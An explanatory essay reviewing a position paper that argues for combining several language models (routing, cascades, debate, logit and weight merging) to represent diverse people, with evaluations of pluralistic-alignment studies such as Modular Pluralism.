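# "When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules": the case for combining language models to represent diverse people

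## Why the authors say one language model is not enough

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Most people who use LLMs use a general-purpose one, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, which a single company built to handle every kind of request from every kind of user. In *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that one such model is not enough. They propose multi-LLM collaboration, in which several models work together, and expect it to represent the world's data, skills and people better than one model does.

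"When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules" is a position paper by Shangbin Feng, of the University of Washington, and twelve co-authors. The preprint came out in February 2025 and lists their affiliations as the University of Washington, Google, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of Texas at Austin. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, published the final version in July 2026. The paper argues for combining language models and reviews existing methods, several of them Feng's own, but reports no new experiments.

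A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In training, the model predicts the next token over and over in a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as questions with good answers. Alignment means making a model behave as people want. Developers often do this by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This method doesn't settle whose preferences to use. Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment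 for attempts to reflect the differing values of many groups instead of one averaged preference.

Feng and colleagues make their argument in running prose. The numbered premises here are a reconstruction:

1. One model underrepresents data, skills and people.
2. Further training does not readily repair this.
3. A pool of models covers more than one model.
4. The way the models are combined keeps that coverage in the output.

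The authors argue for the first two claims directly and support the others mostly with the methods they survey. A reader could accept the first two and still reject the conclusion. For example, a pool of models might include one that knows Yoruba proverbs well but produce answers that never draw on that model.

### Gaps in data, skills and people

A model's training text doesn't cover anything that happened after the developers collected it. It should also exclude private and copyrighted texts, as Feng and colleagues point out, though these may be exactly what a personalized answer needs. Small languages and dialects are included, but there is far more text in the majority varieties, which drowns them out. Unwritten social norms hardly appear at all.

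None of this is in much doubt, but it applies to every model that learns this way, including each model in a pool. Collaboration therefore helps only where somebody trains an additional model on the missing text. The authors' case is strongest for private data. A hospital, for example, could train a small model on its own records, keep it on its own machines and let it exchange text with a large general model. Even then, Feng and colleagues concede that outsiders may be able to extract training data from a model, and they leave the safeguards to future work.

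On skills, the authors argue that no single model is best at everything. They write that none is "Pareto-optimal", which is slightly off, since any outright leader in one skill is Pareto-optimal (no rival can beat it everywhere). Their evidence is leaderboard rankings from 24 November 2024. Gemini led Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o led HELM, which gives weight to question answering and mathematics. A fine-tuned version of the Chinese model InternLM led Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The authors add that all of these models would rank poorly beside multilingual models on tests of less common languages and dialects, but they give no scores to support this.

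Two years later, all of those models are out of date, but different models still lead on different tasks. Arena (2026), the successor to Chatbot Arena, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for everyday chat on 22 November 2026, with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth, with 1,502. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the same rankings, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first in web development, where Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth, and first by a wide margin as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also ranks it first of 74 models on an index of nine tests, though it needs 44 minutes per task against a median of 13 for comparable models. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of eleven professional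 fields, while calling it bad at software engineering.

The claim about skills still holds, but its importance depends on the task. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a 25-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2 in about 54 of 100 decided comparisons. Someone who picked the lower-rated model for chat would barely notice. The choice matters more in agent work, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27% and the runner-up 19%.

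The claim about people bears most directly on pluralism. The paper supports it with studies from 2023 and 2024, in which models took on a West-centred persona and leaned towards the majority opinions in their training text. Newer models still show this lean. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as arranged marriage and whether to question a doctor, as if from users in ten countries. He compared the advice with World Values Survey answers from those countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. In Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which he attributes to old stereotypes in the training text.

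The direction of these gaps is more believable than their size. Two other language models scored the advice, and their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). The study also subtracts a rescaled survey answer, about divorce or the importance of religion, from the advice's rating, as though both were measured on the same scale. Japan comes out as more individualist than the United States on that scale (4.07 against 3.52), so it may also be measuring something like secular attitudes.

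Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked how far anyone can trust such measurements. They put ten survey questions to twelve models, most of them small open ones, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which political scientists arrange countries by two scales: from survival to self-expression, and from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to place. The other ten all landed in the self-expressive half of the map, in keeping with the Western lean that earlier studies had found, and four of those ten were Chinese. The exact positions were much less solid. For each model and question, the authors computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

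NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when only the random seed changes, σ_prompt is the same measure when the wording of the prompt changes, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the average answers of the different models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and a change of tone in the prompt moved one model 2.4 units, about the distance between two countries. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as a warning against reading much into any one model's coordinates. The ratio also matters to the case for collaboration. Because σ_culture is the denominator, a high ratio can mean that a model is noisy or that the models hardly differ on that question. If they hardly differ, combining them adds little.

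A model also underrepresents people when it gives one answer where people give many. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier work that found that models' answers vary less than people's, especially when the models are fine-tuned to follow instructions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians and twelve leading models 50 clinical dilemmas, including one about holding a psychiatric patient against the patient's will. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Each model answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. Its answers varied no more where the physicians split than where they agreed.

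Consistency becomes a problem when many people use the same model, because they all encounter one set of priorities, whereas the patients of 25 physicians encounter 25. It is not a fault in itself, since a physician who faced the same case ten times would presumably repeat herself too. The twelve models differed from one another, and most fell within the range of the physicians. This finding is better support for using several models than any evidence about people in the paper itself, though it comes from forced choices in one profession.

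Relying on one model also means relying on one team of developers. Feng and colleagues describe such teams as increasingly homogeneous, with big technology companies, researchers with advanced degrees, and certain demographic groups overrepresented. They cite a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission report on the high-tech workforce from 2014 to 2022, but it covers a whole industry, not the few teams that build the leading models, and its data end in the year ChatGPT came out. Their description is plausible, but they have not measured how homogeneous these teams are.

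### The limits of further training

Feng and colleagues argue that developers cannot "trivially" patch these gaps by improving the single model. This is a modest claim, and their reasons differ from gap to gap.

On data, the authors point out that retraining a very large model often enough to keep it current is expensive. Retraining also doesn't make it right to include private text. The usual alternative is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The authors doubt that models make full use of such text. Still, online search is now common enough that Arena ranks models on it separately, and stale knowledge is a smaller problem than the snapshot argument suggests. Thin coverage of a dialect is harder to fix with retrieval, because there may be little text to find.

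Fine-tuning a model to improve one skill changes weights that its other skills depend on, so those skills may get worse. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. It also affects the paper's own proposal to combine models, and the paper later cites it as one reason why nobody can yet cleanly separate one model's expertise from another's.

To represent people better, developers could survey neglected communities and invite contributions, but Feng and colleagues see little or no incentive for companies to do much of this without an obvious profit. They think more web text would not solve the problem either, since models already learn from varied web text and still reproduce the majority views in it.

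The incentive argument also applies to a pool of models, which weakens it. If no company profits from serving a small community, someone else, such as a university or charity, has to pay for that community's model, and they could pay to fine-tune an open general-purpose model instead. The authors also give too little credit to prompting, which needs no training. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found current models closer to public opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. But steering the models through the local language moved their answers closer to local opinion in over 82% of 240 test cases, though this doesn't mean they matched it. A single model is therefore more adaptable than premise 2 implies, but nobody has yet shown that it adapts enough.

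### Two rival positions

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues answer two rival views. One is that developers should keep a single model and augment it with retrieval or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Feng and colleagues grant that both methods partly fill gaps in a model's data and skills. Besides the objections above, they object that the people whom the model serves badly still have no hand in making it.

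The authors also concede that a future single model might represent everything perfectly. They answer that collaboration is the more concrete plan now, and more efficient because it reuses existing models. This seems a good enough reason to research collaboration, but it does not show that one model must fall short. The boundary between the two approaches is also blurry. The authors' examples of collaboration include systems that combine several LoRA add-ons inside one model, so a well-augmented single model could count as either approach.

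The other rival view is that many people could build one model together. Communities could contribute data, engineering teams could train different parts of the model, and users with different values could label the answers they prefer. Feng and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it more natural to combine whole models. People who develop AI in the open already share models routinely. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, hosted 2,134,229 on 4 October 2025. Companies that could afford to run a joint project have competitive reasons to keep their development secret.

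The point about secrecy is the strongest of these, and the count of two million models on Hugging Face is much weaker evidence. The authors describe all of these models as LLMs, but the figure looks like the site's total, which also includes image and speech models. Many uploads are also fine-tuned or compressed copies of a few base models, so they need not represent many people. The reply as a whole is about convenience, and it gives no reason to think that a community's own model would represent it better than a shared model that included the community's data.

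### Who can contribute a model

The paper also claims that collaboration democratizes language technology by letting more people participate. Anyone with a stake could train a model to suit their own needs and budget and add it to the pool, without waiting for the developers of a general-purpose model to take an interest. Methods for combining the models would range from choosing among them to merging their weights.

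The authors then admit a serious limit. Not everyone knows how to train a language model, and people who are already underrepresented are especially unlikely to, so the benefits "will not reach them" if contributing means training. The authors propose an AI agent that would do the work for them. A user would describe in a few sentences what existing models get wrong, and the agent would fetch data, train a model, generate synthetic data to test it and add the model to the pool.

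The authors suggest this as future work and have not built it. Premise 1 is a problem here too, because the agent would have to find text from a community that the available data cover badly. The agent would then judge its work on synthetic tests, and if a general-purpose model wrote them, the tests could have the same blind spots that the user had complained about. The user could try the finished model and complain again, which might catch the worst errors. Somebody would still have to decide which contributed models enter the pool and how much each one counts, and the authors leave open who would decide.

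## Four levels at which models can work together

How much each model in a pool influences the output depends on how the system combines them. Feng and colleagues sort existing methods into four levels. At the API level, a system chooses which model answers a query. At the text level, models use one another's output as input. At the logit level, several models score every possible next token and the system combines the scores. At the weight level, developers combine the numbers inside the models. API and text methods work with any model that accepts prompts, including closed commercial ones, but logit and weight methods need access that many companies don't give.

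### API level

An API (application programming interface) lets a program send prompts to a model and get text back. Most methods at this level use either routing or cascading.

In routing, a small program called a router reads the query and picks a model before any model has answered. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained routers to choose between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes their method as the most prominent one that learns from people's preferences. The main training data were 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. On average, each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes, too few to learn from, so Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by rating and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They discarded the answers and kept only the prompts and the winners.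 They also spent about $700 to add about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

From these data a router learns to estimate the probability that the strong model would win on a query q. It then applies a threshold α between 0 and 1:

send q to the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α, otherwise to the weak one

Raising α saves money by sending more queries to the weak model. In one test, sending about 37% of queries to GPT-4 recovered half the difference in quality between GPT-4 and the cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. A router that chose at random would have to send about 50% to do the same.

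This design is better suited to choosing models by skill than to representing different people. The router receives the query but no information about who is asking, so two people who ask about arranged marriage in the same words get the same model. The votes record which answer visitors preferred, not which community it suited, and 81% of the conversations were in English. A router that served communities would need different labels, and probably some information about the user.

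In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a deferral rule determines whether to accept the answer or pass the query to a stronger model. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) trained a small scoring model to predict whether an answer a to a query q is correct. The system returns the i-th model's answer if its score g(q, a) exceeds a threshold τ_i, and otherwise tries the next model. An optimizer picks the order of the models and the thresholds to maximize accuracy within a budget.

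One of their tasks was to tell from a news headline which way the price of gold was moving. The system learned to query GPT-J, a small open model, first and to accept any answer that scored above 0.96. Otherwise it queried AI21's J1-Large and accepted any answer that scored above 0.37. It sent the remaining headlines to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The gain in accuracy was possible because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of all headlines. The paper also reports savings of up to 98%, but *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that this figure applies to a different trade-off between cost and accuracy.

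The savings depend on how often the small model can answer a query itself. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) notes that every query passed on needs a full run of the larger model. If the small model costs c₁ per query, the large one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share p of the queries, the cascade costs c₁ + p·c₂ per query on average. This is less than c₂ only if p < 1 − c₁/c₂. For example, a small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one must answer more than a tenth of the queries itself for the cascade to save money.

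The scoring model also needs correct answers to learn from. A question about a gold headline has a correct answer, but a question about how to treat one's parents may not. For questions like the second, whoever labels the training data decides which answers count as good enough.

### Text level

Text methods put one model's output into another model's prompt. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out a simple procedure:

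1. Each model answers the question on its own.
2. Each model receives the others' answers and an instruction to update its own in light of them.
3. The models repeat step 2 for as many rounds as the user can afford.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate, so most of their evidence concerns copies of a single model. They also tried mixing ChatGPT with Google's Bard. The copies nearly always converged on a single answer, though nothing guarantees that a debate will end in agreement. The researchers found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers fine-tune them. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

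Convergence is useful in arithmetic. In one word problem, one copy counted 225 gems and another counted 595. After reading each other's working, they settled on 595, the correct answer. But if two models disagree about euthanasia because they learned from different communities, a debate that ends in one answer loses the disagreement that premise 4 requires it to keep.

Models can also give feedback on one another's answers before each revises its own. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library of 26 collaboration methods, includes both debate and feedback. In its versions, one model summarizes the final answers. The user reads only the summary, which may omit a minority's answer even if the debate preserved it.

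Specialist models can also supply knowledge to a general model. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 small specialists, each with 1.3 billion weights and further training on one body of text, such as biomedical papers or news. The specialists write short background documents for each query. The system keeps those closest in meaning to the query, shortens them with a summarizing model and checks them for accuracy. It then gives the general model the remaining text, followed by the query. In another version, the general model first answers whether it needs more information and, if so, what kind. It consults one specialist at a time until it answers no.

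The accuracy check averages two scores, one for whether the summary is faithful to the original document and one for whether text found through a Wikipedia search supports it. Because new facts may lack such support, the system samples from the best-scoring documents instead of always taking the top ones. The check makes sense for facts, but it could be a problem for communities, because a local custom missing from Wikipedia would score badly however accurately a specialist described it. Methods for representing plural values use the same arrangement, with community models as the specialists, so they also depend on how the general model uses the text it receives.

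Feng and colleagues list three weaknesses of text methods in the position paper. Errors spread from one model to the models that read its output, methods that work on one task may not work on another, and running several models is expensive. But a person can read the intermediate texts and see where a view dropped out, which is much harder at the levels below.

### Logit level

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities:

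p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Logit methods combine several models' scores for each token before the system picks the next token. The system adds the scores of some models, called experts, and subtracts the scores of others, called anti-experts.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used one of each to steer a large model without changing its weights. Their method, proxy-tuning, computes

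p = softmax(s_M + s_E − s_A)

where M is the large model, E is a small fine-tuned model and A is the same small model before fine-tuning. Subtracting A from E leaves roughly what the fine-tuning changed, and adding this difference to M makes M behave as if it had had the fine-tuning itself. With a small pair of Llama 2 models as E and A, the large Llama 2 went from producing toxic text on 67% of a set of hateful prompts to producing none. Contrastive decoding, a related method, subtracts a weaker model's scores from a stronger model's to steer the output away from the weaker one's typical mistakes.

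A developer can also multiply the difference s_E − s_A by a number α to control the strength of the steering. On a test of truthfulness, raising α made answers more truthful, but above 0.4 they became less informative, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often. If E were a community model, somebody would have to choose α and so decide how strongly that community's texts influence the large model.

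These methods need scores for the whole vocabulary at every step. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API returned only the five most probable tokens and couldn't continue a half-written answer, so they were limited to multiple-choice questions. The models also need a shared vocabulary, since otherwise there are no matching scores to add. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this requirement by having models predict single bytes, the units in which computers store text. In its experiments, two small OLMo 2 models steered a Llama 3.1 model, which comes from a different developer.

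The arithmetic used to combine the models' probabilities matters as much as the choice of models. Suppose two models are about to write the word that gives their position on a proposed law, and only three tokens are possible. "Averaging" below means taking the mean of the two probabilities for each token, as one of the methods in *MoCo* does. "Multiplying" means taking their product and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which is the same as adding the models' logits.

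| Token | Model A | Model B | Averaging | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| support | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| oppose | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| compromise | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The products are 0.016, 0.016 and 0.0324, which sum to 0.0644, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Multiplying makes "compromise" the most probable token, although neither model gave it the highest probability, because a product is high only where no model gives a very low probability. Averaging keeps both original positions. The same two models can therefore produce a divided population or a moderate one, depending on whether their probabilities are averaged or multiplied. This is why premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3.

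Neither rule suits every purpose. If "support" were a factual error that only model A makes, averaging would repeat it in 41% of answers, and multiplying would suppress it. Averaging also preserves disagreement only across many answers. A user who asks once sees one position, and a system that always picks the most probable token would break the tie the same way for everyone. To show both positions in a single answer, a system needs a different approach, such as a text method that reports both.

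A router that flipped a coin between A and B would also produce 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18 for this word. But the model it chose would then write the rest of the answer alone, whereas under averaging, model B also helps continue sentences that begin with "support", a word it would almost never start with.

### Weight level

In some weight-level methods, developers train separate modules, such as LoRA add-ons, each on its own subject or task. They then train the modules together so that the combined system learns which to use, and it may choose separately for each token, sentence or task.

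Merging goes further and produces one ordinary model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start from a pretrained model with weights θ₀. Fine-tuning it on task t gives new weights θ_t, and the difference between the two is the task vector:

τ_t = θ_t − θ₀

To combine several fine-tuned models, they add up the task vectors, scale the sum by a number λ and add it to the original weights:

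θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n)

They choose λ by trying values on data held back from training. Subtracting a task vector weakens a behaviour, much as an anti-expert does at the logit level.

Addition works well when the task vectors don't interfere. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different image-recognition tasks were close to orthogonal (at right angles), so adding one barely affected the others. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that the method relies critically on this. The assumption may not hold for communities that disagree. If training on two groups' texts changed the same weights by equal and opposite amounts, so that τ₂ = −τ₁, the sum would be zero and the merged model would be the original general-purpose one, with both groups' training lost. Real vectors would not cancel exactly, but the more directly two communities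 disagree, the more reason there is to expect some cancelling.

Merging also requires models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of weights, because the method adds the weights number by number. Ilharco and colleagues merged only models that had started from the same pretrained weights. Other merging methods use more data, either to search for a good mixture with a small set of test questions or to train an additional component that connects the unchanged models.

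These requirements limit who can take part. In *MoCo*, none of the seven logit and weight methods in the main experiment could run on a pool of general-purpose models from three developers (Qwen, Llama and OLMo). For a larger mixed pool, *MoCo* first trained copies of one Qwen model to imitate each of the others, and then merged the copies. Collaboration is meant to draw on differences between models, but communities that build their models independently may well start from different ones. Without this additional training, they could then use only two of the four levels, API and text.

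### Cost

The published version of the position paper adds a paragraph, absent from the preprint, that ranks the levels by the computing resources they need at inference, when people use the finished system. From most to least, the order is text, logit, API, weight. Text methods need the most because several models write text and wait for one another's output, which takes time and memory. Weight methods need the least because they usually leave only one model to run. The authors don't explain the middle of the ranking, but the reason is fairly clear, since logit methods run every model for every token and API methods are designed to run as few models as possible.

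An appendix to *MoCo* gives formulas for the computation each method needs, so readers can check the ranking. The table below applies these formulas to three models of equal size and measures computation in runs of a single model.

| Method | Level | Formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over r = 2 rounds | text | n × r | 6 |
| Knowledge Card | text | n | 3 |
| Averaging probabilities | logit | n | 3 |
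| Cascade that passes on half the queries at each step | API | 1 + ½ + ¼ | 1.75 |
| Routing by a language model | API | 1 + router | up to 2 |
| Merging | weight | 1 | 1 |

The ranking holds for typical methods, with ties at the edges. Knowledge Card costs the same as averaging probabilities here, and a router that is tiny compared with the models would make routing about as cheap as merging. (The "up to 2" assumes a router no larger than the models.)

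The formulas also use the largest model's size for every model, which overstates the compute that small specialists need. One of the original Knowledge Card specialists had about a hundredth as many weights as the general model, so 25 of that size would add only about a quarter to its compute if each wrote one text of the same length. Adding small community models to a large main model could therefore take fairly little extra compute, even though text methods rank as the most compute-intensive.

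A method that needs little compute at inference can still need a lot beforehand. Model Swarms, a weight-level method that searches for better weights, leaves only one model to run, but it first has to test every model in the pool over many rounds.

Feng and colleagues also classify methods by when collaboration happens. During pretraining, developers can divide the training text and train a specialist on each part. During post-training, including fine-tuning and alignment, several models can judge answers or write training examples for one another. Most existing methods work at inference, where they can reuse finished models. The levels aren't sharply separated. In one method, a model hands over individual tokens to another. The position paper lists this method at both the text and logit levels, while *MoCo* puts it at the API level.

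### Obstacles to wider use

Encapsulation lets programmers work together on large software, because each component has a defined interface and a change inside one doesn't unexpectedly alter the others. Feng and colleagues concede that collaboration between language models has nothing as reliable, partly because of catastrophic forgetting.

The preprint says that this is a problem "especially" at the weight level, but the published version drops that word. The preprint's wording seems more accurate. With a router, an operator knows which model wrote each answer and can remove that model without changing the others. After a merge, a community could withdraw or correct its contribution only if the developers had kept the separate weights and repeated the merge. Even then, the remaining models might behave differently when merged without it.

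The other obstacle is the "limited uptake" of these methods in industry, which both versions report. The authors suggest that many methods need extra parts, such as trained routers, while people who share models online usually share only the weights. They want future methods to work with shared models as they are.

This description was out of date, at least for routing, before the paper was published in July 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. That is API-level collaboration in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But both models came from OpenAI, and the router chose between them to match the effort to the question. The paper's argument for representing diverse people requires collaboration with models from other developers or communities.

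## Representing plural values with community models

The main example of such collaboration is Modular Pluralism, a system in which a large general-purpose model receives comments from several small models, each fine-tuned on the texts of one community. Feng and colleagues cite it in their position paper when arguing that combining models can reduce the cultural and political biases of a single one. Feng also led the work on Modular Pluralism. The system aims at three kinds of pluralism, and the evidence differs for each.

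### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a value, perspective or group's outlook on request. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

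*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference between Overton, steerable and distributional models with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton model would cover the views that the city should expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or leave things as they are. A steerable model told to prioritize people with limited mobility would argue consistently from that priority. If 50% of residents wanted broad expansion, 30% wanted exemptions and 20% wanted no change, a distributional model asked many times to pick one option would pick each in those proportions.

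Each kind of pluralism can go wrong. An Overton answer can create a false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a common one. Steering can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and somebody first has to decide whose opinions to match. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general product like ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open.

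Researchers often measure distributional pluralism by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers, P, and the population's, Q:

M = ½(P + Q)

D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)]

The sums run over the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions match and grows as they diverge. If people split evenly between yes and no, a model that answers yes 70% of the time is at a distance of 0.14, using natural logarithms, and a model that always answers yes is at 0.46.

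By this measure, alignment training tends to make models less like the public. Sorensen and colleagues found that, on international survey questions, the distance between Llama 2 13B and US respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it. Ordinary text prediction rewards a model for giving each continuation about as often as people write it, but alignment training does not.

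### How Modular Pluralism works

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, made six community models by fine-tuning copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model. Three copies learned from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three from social media with the same leanings. The community models comment on the user's question, and the main model uses their comments in one of three ways:

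- For Overton pluralism, it reads all the comments and summarizes them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best reflects the requested value or group and writes an answer with that comment in view.
- For distributional pluralism, it reads one comment at a time and gives a probability distribution d_i over the possible answers after each. The system then averages these distributions.

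The formula for the average is

d = Σ w_i d_i

where w_i is the weight of community i and the weights sum to 1. Averaging keeps a divided population divided, which multiplying the probabilities may not. But d_i is not a measurement of what community i thinks. It is the main model's own distribution after reading a comment, so if the main model ignores the comment, d_i will be close to what it would have answered anyway.

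### Who sets the weights and picks the communities

Suppose the main model puts support for car-free streets at 0.9 after reading community A's comment, 0.2 after B's and 0.5 after C's. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, overall support is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.54

With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 0.40. The majority has become a minority, although no community has changed its mind.

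*Modular Pluralism* suggests weighting communities by their population shares, such as those of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. This makes sense for predicting a poll, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that such weights are meaningful only if the communities divide the population without gaps or overlaps. The six default communities overlap, since many people read both news and social media. Equal weights need no population data, but the result depends on how the communities are divided. In the example, equal weights give 53% support. Splitting A into two communities that each support the policy at 0.9 raises the figure to 62.5%.

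If the aim is to decide what to do, there may be no correct weights to find. Spizzirri (2026) argues this in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A system that must choose one action still has to trade them off, but on this view no trade-off is correct. The argument applies when someone uses the 54% to decide what to do, but not when distributional pluralism only describes opinion, because counting the people who hold a view doesn't require ranking their values.

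The choice of communities matters more than the weights. Every weighting in the example gives a result between 20% and 90%, so the pool cannot represent a fourth community with 5% support unless somebody adds a model for it. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues count it as a strength of their design that an operator can do this without retraining the main model. They also warn that hateful fringe communities might seek representation in the same way, and that a badly designed pool could reinforce stereotypes. They advise checking that nobody has engineered a community model for malicious purposes and broadening the range of communities. Somebody then has to judge which communities are hateful, and people disagree about that too. Whoever runs the pool therefore gets much of the power that the position paper proposes to take from the developers of a single model.

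### Results in 2024

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues tested six main models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2. They compared Modular Pluralism with three baselines: the main model alone, the main model prompted to reflect diverse values, and a version in which the main model chose one community model by its description and received only that model's comment.

In one steering test, the main model had to judge whether a given value supports a given situation, opposes it or could do either. Aligned ChatGPT was right in 60.0% of cases on its own, 65.9% with the instruction and 73.0% with Modular Pluralism. With a comment from one preselected community model, it was right in only 45.5%. An unsuitable comment can evidently lower accuracy, and having the main model read the comments before choosing one seems to help, although the prompts also differed.

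The Overton test measured value coverage, the share of the values listed for a situation that an answer mentions. A separate text-comparison model checked whether any sentence in the answer implied each value. Coverage rose from 17.1% to 29.4% for aligned Llama 2 13B but fell from 16.8% to 15.0% for the 7B version, possibly because the smaller model is worse at summarizing.

On survey questions from around the world, Modular Pluralism reduced the distance between models' answers and people's answers by 25.8% for the United States but by only 9.3% for Nigeria. This is unsurprising, since the community models were trained on US news and mostly Western social media. For the unaligned version of Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerians' answers grew from 0.274 to 0.296.

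The researchers then added a model fine-tuned on descriptions of Asian culture, which reduced the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%. Adding an African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. These gains are small, and a continent is a very coarse way to define a community, but they are direct evidence for premise 3, that a pool of models can cover more than a single model does.

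The evidence for premise 4, that the way of combining models keeps this coverage, is weaker. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer, even though one matching sentence was enough for a comment to count. The figure was 57.7% for the social media models and 44.7% for the news models. Some of the lost comments may have repeated others. But 33.8% of the sentences in the final answers had no basis in any comment, so the main model was also adding views of its own.

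### A test on health questions

These results came from the team that built the system. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested it independently on health questions, such as whether to abstain from vaccination. Its Overton test measures value coverage in the same way, across 1,649 situations. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) later used the same test to evaluate EthosAgents, a system that replaces the community models with invented personas. The table combines the two papers' results for aligned main models, as percentages of the listed values covered.

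| Main model | Alone | Asked for diverse views | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 |
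| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 |

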